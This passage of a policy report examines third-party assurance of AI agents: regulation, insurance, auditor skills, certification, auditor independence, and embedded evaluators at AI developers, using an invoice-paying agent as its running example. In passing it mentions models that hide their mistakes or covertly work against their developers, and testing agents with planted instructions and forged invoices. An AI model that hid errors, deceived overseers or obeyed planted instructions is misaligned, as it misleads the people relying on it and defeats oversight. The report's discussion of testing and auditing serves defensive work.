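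The federal government also tests models itself, through agreements between developers and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in an agent, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, that an attacker could have used to take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them.

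In June 2026 the president ordered a broader voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before release, as Crowell & Moring note. The White House met the main developers in August to clear up confusion about the rules. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government was not publishing them, which displeased smaller AI companies. This kind of testing can find serious faults, but it gives private assurers little business. They can't audit against rules they haven't seen, and a developer that has passed a government test may feel less need to pay for another.

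### The EU mostly accepts self-assessment

The EU's AI Act regulates far more companies than the Illinois law but seldom requires them to use an outside assessor. It classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, so an agent that books meeting rooms isn't high-risk just because it acts autonomously. An agent that screens job applicants is normally high-risk because recruitment appears in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses.

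Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (usually the company that markets it under its own name) must show that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. For most uses in Annex III, Article 43 lets the provider do this itself by reviewing its own quality management and technical documentation, then signing a declaration.

Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are the main exception within Annex III. Their providers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied recognised European standards or specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. For AI used as a safety component in a product such as a lift, the existing law on that product determines whether an outsider must check it.

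These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, moved the Annex III date to 2 December 2027 and the date for regulated products to 2 August 2028. Any demand the duties create for notified bodies will therefore come later.

A company that uses a high-risk system must also follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. None of this requires an outside assessor. But a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. This could easily happen with an agent, because a company can give it a new purpose by changing a few lines of instructions.

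The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, generally calls for them to use independent external evaluators too, with exceptions, for instance when a developer can't find a qualified one. As in the US, the strongest pressure to hire outsiders therefore falls on model developers, who are several steps up the supply chain from the company that deploys an agent.

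### Singapore arranges trial engagements

Singapore began with practical trials. In February 2025, its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that IMDA set up, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Each pair chose the risks that mattered for a particular application, then designed and ran tests for them.

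The organisers published the lessons in May 2025. Deciding what to test took a lot of work, because the important risks depended on how the organisation used the application. Ready-made test data rarely fitted, so the testers often had to create their own. They learned more by checking intermediate steps than by looking only at final answers. For example, a tester who sees only that a payment was wrong can't tell whether the invoice agent misread the invoice or retrieved the wrong order. Automated graders helped testers assess large numbers of results, but people had to design the graders carefully and check their output.

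The pilot showed that a small testing firm could examine a real application without testing the underlying model from scratch. It is weaker evidence of commercial demand, because the participants were volunteers introduced by a government body, and a company that joins a standalone trial may not pay for the same work every year.

IMDA and the foundation followed it in July 2025 with the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which continues the matchmaking and also covers agents. In January 2026 IMDA published a governance framework for agentic AI. It recommends testing whether an agent completes its task, follows policy and uses its tools correctly, and repeating tests because an agent's behaviour can vary. Singapore's programme is entirely voluntary, but all of it applies to companies that deploy agents, which makes it more relevant to the manufacturer than any of the American laws.

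### What an insurer can demand

An insurer can make testing a condition of cover without waiting for legislation. It can refuse to quote without an independent report on the agent. It can also charge more for an untested agent or limit the payout. The policy can require the manufacturer to keep the £5,000 limit inside the payment system and to retest the agent whenever the vendor changes the model.

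English law limits how harshly an insurer can enforce such terms. Under the Insurance Act 2015, breaking a warranty (a strict promise in the policy) normally suspends cover until the policyholder fixes the breach. The insurer also generally can't use a broken term to reject a claim if the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss in the circumstances in which it happened. If the manufacturer missed a retest, the insurer would still have to pay for a laptop stolen afterwards, but it would have a much better case for refusing a claim if the untested model paid a forged invoice.

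Whether this creates demand depends on the money at stake. Let *p₀* be the yearly chance of a loss with an untested agent, *p₁* the chance with a tested one, and *S* the size of the loss. The most that an insurer could take off the premium for lower expected losses is

Saving = (p₀ − p₁) × S

If testing halves the yearly chance of a £500,000 loss from 2% to 1%, the expected saving is £5,000 a year. That would buy only a few days of a specialist's time, and a thorough examination of one company's agent would probably cost more. But if 200 customers use the same product and face the same risk, the combined saving is £1 million a year, enough to pay for a thorough examination. Insurance is therefore more likely to lead vendors to buy assurance than to persuade individual operators to do so. However, a test of the vendor's product wouldn't reveal that one customer had given its agent a forgotten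 credential with a £50,000 limit.

There is a small market for such cover. Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, began offering liability cover backed by Lloyd's insurers in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, has written a standard for agents called AIUC-1 and links insurance to independent testing against it. Other insurers are moving towards excluding AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies.

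Those exclusions would matter little to the manufacturer, since general liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, and a misdirected payment is neither. It would claim on its crime or cyber policy instead. Some crime policies cover losses when a fraudster deceives an employee into sending money. Policy wording that predates such agents could determine whether an agent counts as an employee, and whether anyone was deceived if no person read the invoice. A policyholder would benefit from settling these questions before using the agent.

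Insurers also lack the claims history they use to price ordinary risks. For agents, they would need to know how many were in use, how many payments each made, and the frequency and size of losses. They would also need the model version and permissions behind each claim, because figures for last year's agent may be useless for this year's. Small losses that companies absorb without claiming do not appear in the data.

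Even with a good history of individual losses, an insurer could still face many claims at once. If a thousand policyholders use agents built on one model, a single bad update could produce a thousand claims in a week. Independent assurance can identify shared dependencies, but it can't spread the risk across companies that all rely on the same supplier. An insurer may therefore cap its exposure to each model, however well the agents perform in tests.

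### What the invoice agent's operator has to buy

The table shows how far each arrangement reaches.

| Arrangement | Who is checked, and by whom | Against what | Start | Effect on the invoice agent's operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large model developers, by an independent auditor | The Act's safety section and the developer's own framework | 1 January 2028 | No duty |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Anyone who chooses an audit, by a designated or registered auditor | Criteria and standards still to be settled | Criteria by 2028, register by 2029 | No duty to buy an audit |
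| White House Accord | Six signatories, by an external auditor of their choice | The company's own controls | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | No duty |
| US government testing | Developers that agree to it, by CAISI | Tests agreed or chosen for each model | Agreements since August 2024 | No duty |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers, usually by themselves and sometimes by a notified body | The Act's requirements | December 2027 or August 2028 | No duty while the agent only pays invoices |
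| Singapore's pilot and sandbox | Volunteers that deploy AI, by specialist testers | Risks chosen for each application | February 2025 | Open to volunteers |
| Insurance | The policyholder or its vendor, by an assurer the insurer accepts | The policy's conditions | When the insurer asks | Could be a condition of cover |

None of these laws requires the manufacturer to buy assurance for its agent. The Illinois duty doesn't apply because the manufacturer hasn't trained a frontier model. The EU's Act may not apply to this British company, and paying business invoices isn't a high-risk use under the Act anyway. The agent's use could become high-risk if the manufacturer sold into the EU and had the agent assess the creditworthiness of sole traders, who are individuals as well as businesses. Even then, the provider could carry out the conformity assessment itself.

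The manufacturer might still benefit from audits required of other companies. If the Illinois law covers the developer of its agent's model, then from 2028 or soon after the manufacturer will be able to read a redacted audit report. The report could help an assurer judge how well the developer manages safety, but it would cover catastrophic risks, not whether the model can spot a duplicate invoice.

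For now, any obligation to have the agent itself checked must come from a contract. A bank could require a report before letting the agent make payments, and a large customer could ask for one before placing an order. An insurer whose policy covers the agent's mistakes has the most direct reason to insist on a report, since it would have to pay for them.

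## Who are the assurers, and who checks their competence?

An insurer that asks for a report on the invoice agent must first decide whose reports it will accept. Anyone in the UK can sell AI assurance without a licence, and providers come from AI safety research, product testing, accountancy and computer security. Each field is good at examining a different part of the agent.

### Who could examine the invoice agent?

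Specialist evaluators know most about how advanced models behave when they act on their own. METR, a non-profit in California, measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. Apollo Research, in London, looks for models that deceive the people overseeing them. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, builds tools for studying model behaviour, including one for searching large collections of run logs. All three publish much of their research, so outsiders can judge their methods. But they mainly study models from the leading developers. The manufacturer's assurer might learn from their findings that the model inside the agent sometimes hides its mistakes, but wouldn't learn whether the vendor's software catches a hidden mistake before the money is sent.

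Testing and certification firms have long experience of repeating the same test in the same way for many clients. UL Solutions, an American company, became known for testing the safety of electrical goods. The British Standards Institution (BSI) is the UK's national standards body and also sells certificates. In October 2026 it launched three assessment schemes for AI products. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* names DEKRA, SGS and two German TÜV companies among BSI's competitors.

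BSI's test for applications built on language models comes closest to what the manufacturer needs. It covers the finished application, with the customer's data, prompts and safeguards, and measures qualities such as correctness and factual consistency. But it is for applications that produce text, such as chatbots and summarising tools, so it would not cover the agent's payments. BSI also assesses how well a company manages the risks of a particular product, and it helps makers of high-risk biometric systems prepare for assessment under EU law. It can't yet issue the EU certificate for those systems because it is still waiting to become a notified body.

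Accountancy firms bring practices from financial audit, such as tracing a sample of payments back to the original documents. PwC, one of the four largest, launched a service called Assurance for AI in 2025. Accountants can do such work under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than historical accounts. The standard allows two levels of assurance. For "reasonable assurance", the accountant does enough work to state, for example, that the £5,000 limit operated effectively from January to March. For "limited assurance", the accountant does less work and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest otherwise.

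Esther Mallowah, head of technology policy at the accountancy body ICAEW, thinks accountants can apply ISAE 3000 to AI but considers it debatable whether the standard is sufficient (ICAEW, *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, 2025). Her doubt is reasonable because ISAE 3000 covers how to plan, document and report an engagement but contains no method for testing whether a hidden instruction in an invoice can make an agent divert a payment.

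Start-ups that specialise in attacking AI systems can supply that part. Gray Swan runs contests in which outsiders try to make agents break their rules, and Mindgard, which grew out of research at Lancaster University, sells automated attacks on AI systems. A firm of this kind could test a copy of the invoice agent with thousands of forged invoices. It would be less able to judge whether the manufacturer's staff follow up the agent's warnings. A bank or insurer also has only a short record by which to judge the firm.

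The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, are public institutes that test advanced models for governments. They don't certify products, and the manufacturer can't hire them, but private assurers can use their published research and free tools such as Inspect.

A thorough examination of the invoice agent might therefore need an accountancy firm to check the payment controls and a start-up to run the attacks. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or forming consortia when no single organisation has all the necessary expertise. The firm that signs the report must then vouch for work it could not have done itself, so it needs a way to judge whether its partners are competent.

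### What does an AI auditor need to know?

The UK government studied this question for its roadmap with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. It says every kind of AI auditor needs to understand risks and how to reduce them, regulation and ethics, and the client's sector. Auditors must also be able to judge a system's technical compliance and its wider effects on society.

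Beyond this common core, people who audit governance rely more on skills such as leadership and strategy, while people who test systems need deeper technical knowledge. At the manufacturer, a technical auditor would try to get a forged invoice paid. A governance auditor might ask who can switch the agent off, and whether that person would be willing to do it in the last week of the financial year.

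Courses in cyber security, data science, internal audit and AI governance each teach some of the skills an AI auditor needs, but the study found no clear route into the job. Firms mostly train their own AI auditors because outside courses are expensive or have little practical use. In ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, a practitioner named Miller says there is "no university course for this" and describes the learning as self-driven.

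Clients can't easily compare one firm's in-house training with another's. Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, told a conference in September 2026 that people in the field use the term "assurance" in slightly different ways and that career routes are still developing. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that she also presented a survey in which 35% of BCS members called AI the single biggest skills gap and about four in five wanted recognised ethical training or certification. The survey covered AI skills in general, so it is only indirect evidence of a shortage of assurers.

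### The consortium that is meant to build a profession

In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium for an initial year. BCS leads it, and Emma McGuigan, a BCS fellow, chairs it. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the other founding members are the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), BSI, NPL, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. The trade body techUK runs an industry advisory group. The core group includes no accountancy body and none of the specialist evaluators, although some may be observers or advisers.

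Its three main tasks for the first year are the ones promised in the roadmap: the voluntary code of ethics, the skills framework and the map of what assurers need to see.

BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* now divides the work into five workstreams. Of the two added since the roadmap, one covers data standards and international compatibility, and the other covers how the profession should grow. The plan is also more ambitious about registration. The government's roadmap wanted the code and the skills framework in place before anyone worked towards a register, but BCS now lists a registration process among the results due in the first year.

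BCS has an interest in this outcome because it already registers IT professionals. Before the roadmap came out, it had called for AI assurers to be registered, and it says its recommendations "feature throughout the Roadmap". The public seems to like the idea. In a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 UK adults, reported in the Engineering Council's *Industry news*, 82% believed that IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be registered and held to independent standards. The survey is a fair measure of what people want from a profession, but it isn't evidence that a register improves audits.

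By December 2026 the consortium appeared to have published none of its three main products. techUK's *One year on*, the agenda for a summit, listed an account of progress on the code. In December, techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* said the consortium was "driving work on the profession" but named no finished document. The work isn't late, because the first year runs until June 2027. But it had an awkward start, because DSIT's abolition in July left BCS waiting to hear which part of government the consortium would belong to, as Penketh reported in *All change in government departments for the tech sector*.

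If a certification scheme follows, it will probably cover auditors first. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, the trade body techUK calls auditing the most mature part of the market.

### Should the mark go to the person, the method or the firm?

A mark for individuals would show that somebody has the knowledge and skill to assure AI. It could be a certificate, normally earned by studying a particular subject, or a place on a professional register. To register people, a professional authority compares their skills and experience with a set standard. The government's model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which has a common standard of competence for its profession and recognises specialisms within it.

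Certifying individual assurers depends on agreement about what they should know, and then on courses and examinations built around it, none of which exist yet. The government's roadmap gives neither a price nor a start date for a scheme, and the government thinks it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body straight away.

Process certification would apply to a method, such as a bias audit or a performance test. An assurer would show a certification body that it carries out the method in a recognised and repeatable way. Two assurers with the same certificate would then be more likely to reach the same conclusion about the invoice agent.

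The government worries that this route would be slow, expensive and rigid. It cites a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. Certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the expense. The comparison is imperfect because audit methods differ from products, but a similar delay would be serious for assurers. A method for testing agents could be out of date by the time it was certified, and the assurer might need a new certificate for each improvement. Assurers also combine methods differently for each client, so a certificate for one method would be weak evidence about the whole job.

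UKAS accredits firms, and buyers can look up accredited certifiers through the CertCheck service. Accreditation can deal with problems that a personal qualification can't, such as a firm giving a well-qualified auditor two days to do two weeks' work. But UKAS needs a standard to judge a firm against, and few exist in this field. AI assurance services vary so much that the government doubts anyone could easily write general requirements for all of them.

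The government put individuals first because it considered the market too immature for the other two routes. That makes sense while methods are changing quickly, since a good auditor can learn a new test without waiting for a committee to approve it. The drawback is that clients buy reports from firms, so for some years the manufacturer's insurer may be able to check that the person who signed a report is qualified, but not whether the firm gave that person enough time, access and freedom to do the work.

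### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate leaves out

Formal certification is more developed for the companies that make and use AI. Under ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, an organisation can obtain a certificate for its AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to run its AI work. It must assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, monitor those systems and correct what goes wrong. The certifier's auditors read documents, interview staff and sample records to check whether the organisation meets the standard. A certificate normally lasts three years, and the auditors visit each year.

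If the invoice agent's vendor holds this certificate, the manufacturer has some evidence that someone at the vendor is responsible for faults and that the vendor has a procedure for fixing them. But the auditors don't have to test the agent on any invoices. A vendor could keep excellent records of an agent that regularly pays forged invoices, though the problem might come to light if someone asked why the corrections weren't working. The certificate also may not cover the team that built the agent, so the manufacturer should check its scope.

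A separate standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, came out in July 2025. It adds rules for AI to the general requirements for bodies that certify management systems, including rules on what their auditors must know. When the government published its roadmap two months later, UKAS was running a pilot to accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation should make the certificates more reliable, but it doesn't widen what they cover.

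### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

AIUC-1 is more direct because its auditors look at the agent as well as the company behind it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up that links insurance to testing, published the standard in 2025. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An auditor reviews the company's policies and controls, and testers attack the agent. They might plant instructions in a document or try to get the agent to use a tool when it shouldn't.

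The certificate lasts a year, and the company has to repeat the technical tests at least every three months. Schellman, an American firm that audits security and compliance, was the first auditor AIUC approved. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, and UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, are among the companies that have announced certificates.

An AIUC-1 certificate for the invoice agent would be much better evidence about its behaviour than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the vendor. The manufacturer would know that independent testers had tried to break the product and would soon try again. It would still need to ask which version they tested and which tools that version could use, because its own agent has access to its bank account and supplier list. The manufacturer also couldn't tell from a pass what share of payments the agent gets right.

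AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors and arranges the insurance, which is an unusual combination. Insurance may give it a reason to keep the tests demanding, because claims on certified agents would damage the business. But AIUC also wants companies to pass, and no national accreditation body appears to check its choice of auditors.

### Who should audit the auditors?

Financial auditors in the United States have had an outside inspector since 2002. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after auditors approved the accounts of Enron and WorldCom, two large companies that collapsed amid accounting fraud. The board is a non-profit corporation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal financial regulator, supervises it. The board registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets their standards and inspects samples of their work.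 It can fine a firm or revoke its registration.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for auditors of the most advanced AI. The government would give final approval to its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, but it should be able to change as quickly as a private company. They propose several tiers of accreditation and specialist endorsements, so that a firm might qualify to audit a developer's cyber security without claiming expertise in everything else. They also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public research on how good audits are.

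The proposal's contributors, who may not agree with all of it, include staff at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, UL Solutions and AIUC. The new body could end up supervising some of these organisations, which makes their involvement more creditable, but established firms can also gain from entry rules that newcomers struggle to meet. The proposal covers audits of frontier developers, so it would not apply to a firm that examined only the invoice agent.

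The case for inspection is that a client sees little more than the final report, and a careless auditor can write the same clean report as a careful one. An inspector can open the files behind it. Suppose a share *p* of an assurer's audits are poor, and an inspector picks *k* of them at random from a large number. The chance of finding at least one poor audit is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one audit in five is poor, an inspector who always recognises poor work has about a 67% chance of finding at least one poor audit in a sample of five, and about an 89% chance in a sample of ten. To recognise poor work on agents, the inspector needs complete run logs and must understand the tests at least as well as the assurer does. Few people understand the tests that well, and assurers want to hire them too.

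The PCAOB has struggled to ensure sound audits even though financial auditing has well-established methods. Its inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had given an opinion without enough evidence to support it. Inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. In 2019 the accountancy firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million, partly because staff had obtained confidential lists of upcoming inspections and used them to revise past audit work. Investors would have known much less about the weak audits without the inspections, though these cases can also be read as a failure of oversight.

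A more serious objection for AI is that an overseer could entrench poor methods. In the roadmap, the government warns that certifying assurance processes now might suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. Brundage and colleagues also worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Suppose an overseer decided in 2027 that every payment agent must face the same 200 forged invoices. Vendors would tune their agents to pass that test while fraudsters devised forgeries it didn't cover, and an assurer with a better test would still have to run the official one.

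AIUC revises its standard every quarter to keep up, so certificates from different quarters may not mean the same thing. A safer approach for an overseer would be to start with duties that will still make sense when the tests change. California's planned register roughly does this, with rules on keeping evidence and disclosing gaps in access. An overseer could also require assurers to report failed tests and to put at least one person who has tested agents on each team. It could leave the choice of tests open until inspectors have compared enough old reports with later losses to know which tests found the faults that mattered.

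## Who pays the assurer, and can it stay independent?

Even if an overseer can punish an assurer for careless work, a client can still punish it for being careful. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that in most outside audits of algorithms, the audited company hires and pays a separate organisation to do the audit. If the invoice agent's vendor wants a report to show its customers, it chooses the assurer, negotiates the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year.

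A vendor that chooses its own assurer can distort the result without anyone offering a bribe. It can ask several assurers how they would test the agent, then hire the one with the least demanding plan. It could also hire one assurer after another until one passes the agent. If each assurer independently has a 10% chance of passing an agent that should fail, a vendor that tries seven has a 52% chance of getting at least one pass, and it may publish only that result.

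The vendor can also limit what the assurer tests. An assurer that may test the model but not the payment tool can truthfully report that it found no serious fault, even if the payment tool has one. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI developers usually share private information with assessors under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The developers can strongly influence what the assessors examine, when they examine it and what they publish.

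An assurer that earns 40% of its income from one vendor risks losing next year's contract if it writes a harsh report. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, add that assessors may own shares in the company they examine or hope to work there later. They cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts.

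### Why careful work can lose to cheap work

Even a manufacturer that wants a careful examination may struggle to buy one, because careful and careless assurers can deliver similar reports. The economist George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how buyers' inability to judge quality can drive good products out of a market.

Suppose a careful examination is worth £80,000 to the manufacturer and costs the assurer £50,000, while a careless one is worth £5,000 and costs almost nothing. If a share *q* of assurers are careful and the manufacturer can't tell which, the most it should pay is

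Price = q × £80,000 + (1 − q) × £5,000

Careful assurers cover their costs only if *q*, the share of assurers who are careful, is at least 60%. At 50%, the price is at most £42,500, so careful assurers lose money on every job. As they leave the market, *q* and the price fall further. Accreditation and reputation can slow this decline, but reputations form slowly when most faulty agents cause no visible loss for months.

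If a vendor's customers accept reports from careful and careless assurers alike, the vendor may prefer a careless one, even when it knows which is which. Better information about assurers won't fix this unless the customers have it too.

### A trial with polluting factories

The best evidence that payment rules matter comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year trial that the four economists ran with the state's pollution regulator. The trial randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new rules.

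Each plant under the new rules got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat fee from a central pool. Soon afterwards, other engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants, a procedure known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but back-checks put the figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied.

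The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest ones. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement in reporting did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. But because the plants received all the changes together, the trial can't show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks, or back-checks without random assignment.

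AI assurance lacks several of the conditions that made this work. The Gujarat auditors measured physical quantities against legal limits, whereas assurers have no agreed measure of how well an agent resists forged invoices. Audits of AI agents are also harder to repeat, because the vendor may have replaced the model before a second assurer tests it, while a second engineer in Gujarat could return to the same chimney. The Gujarat regulator could also order a plant to close, which gave its owners a reason to cut pollution once auditors reported honestly. No regulator has a comparable rule for an invoice agent that fails a test.

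Random assignment also needs enough clients and enough competent assurers. Many companies use agents, but nobody can compel them to join such a scheme. Frontier developers are easier for lawmakers to regulate, as Illinois has shown, but there are only a few of them, and few organisations can examine their models.

### Would a clearinghouse work?

The closest proposal for AI is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a policy memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh. They want a federal clearinghouse to accredit private auditors, oversee them and assign them to AI developers. Developers that opt in would pay fees to finance the system. They think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, but that government can still supervise private auditors.

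They overstate the problem slightly when they write that AI safety claims rely "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select. CAISI also tests models, and outside researchers study released ones without being hired. But companies can refuse to let CAISI test their models, and outside researchers usually can't see unreleased models or internal records.

Neutral assignment is the strongest part of the plan because a developer could not shop for a lenient auditor, and an auditor would not lose its next job by annoying the developer. The clearinghouse could also pay for back-checks, since it would have the money and a choice of firms.

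The opt-in fee is the weak part. Let *B* be what a developer gains by joining, *F* the fee, *π* the chance that an audit publishes something damaging, and *L* the loss if it does. A developer that cares only about money joins if

B > F + π × L

Suppose joining is worth $20 million to a developer, the fee is $5 million and a damaging report would cost the developer $100 million. A developer that puts the chance of such a report at 5% has an expected cost of $10 million and joins. One that puts it at 30% has an expected cost of $35 million and does not join. The system would therefore tend to attract the developers that least need an audit.

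Developers would have much more reason to join the system if customers assumed the worst about every developer that stayed out. But a developer with something to hide could say it stayed out because of the fee or the risk to its trade secrets. Governments could press such developers to join by buying AI only from those that take part.

Companies could also receive legal benefits for being verified. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a rival plan in which companies volunteer for verification in return for "a trusted signal" and legal clarity. Drafts of California's SB 813 included a similar benefit, but the state largely dropped it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

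Pooling the fees also makes the clearinghouse dependent on its contributors. If five developers contribute equally and can leave at will, one dissatisfied developer can take away 20% of the budget. The clearinghouse would then fear losing a client, which is the pressure it was meant to spare the auditors. Long commitments would help, but a compulsory fee would be better. American public companies must pay a levy that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, so they can't cut off its funding when they dislike an inspection. However, they still choose and pay their own auditors.

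The clearinghouse would work best alongside a duty like the one in Illinois, where the law requires covered developers to buy an audit. Lawmakers could keep that duty and let the clearinghouse choose the auditor.

### Other people who could pay

An insurer that covers the invoice agent wants an accurate report, but it also wants to sell policies and has little interest in harm its policies exclude. If they exclude data leaks, its assurer might check payments thoroughly but ignore whether the agent leaks suppliers' bank details.

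Buyers want to know about a wider range of faults, but each would prefer that somebody else paid. Credit rating agencies sold their ratings to investors until the early 1970s, when they began charging the companies they rated. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. A trade association could avoid this problem by collecting money from all its members, provided they agreed on what to test.

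Assurers funded by donations or public grants don't depend on their clients' money, but their funders have interests too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded much research on catastrophic AI risk. Such ties may influence which risks an evaluator studies, though they don't show that its findings are wrong. For example, a donor worried about human extinction has little reason to fund tests of invoice software. Public grants depend on government budgets and ministers' decisions, and a government that wants AI companies to grow also has an interest in what evaluators find.

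Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest that come from job moves rather than fees. Brundage and colleagues want people to wait before moving from a developer to its auditor or the other way round. They also want standard contract terms, to make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor, and compulsory disclosure of financial ties. Disclosure would cost little and could start immediately. A reader who learns that an assurer gets 40% of its income from the vendor has reason to be suspicious, but still can't tell whether the assurer softened its findings or by how much.

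### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access".

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-level access. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools similar to those Anthropic's own risk assessment teams use, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without approval. Anthropic may remove only a few types of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

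UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but can still publish without Anthropic's permission. Those in the bottom tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR has in the past declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Anthropic has also chosen Accenture as an evaluator. The consultancy partnered with Anthropic in December 2025 to help large companies adopt its models, so it has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success even if it owns no shares.

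OpenAI's arrangements are tighter. On 16 November it named its first assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Their terms differ, and two of the four have published a good deal of detail about theirs.

Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models work covertly against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

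Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, due to start in early December, of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides computing, devices and desks. OpenAI approves the review's staff and decides on requests for further access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce controls its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

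Transluce says that this isn't employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support the objection.

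Goodfire, by contrast, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and he has a point. The work may make the models safer, but Goodfire would have trouble giving an independent opinion on problems it had helped to fix.

Formal access is also less useful if employees are afraid to use it. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

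Anthropic compares its programme to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Banks can't remove those inspectors, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators in voluntarily. METR's right to publish is valuable, but it would be safer if METR also had a legal right to continued access.

### Grading independence

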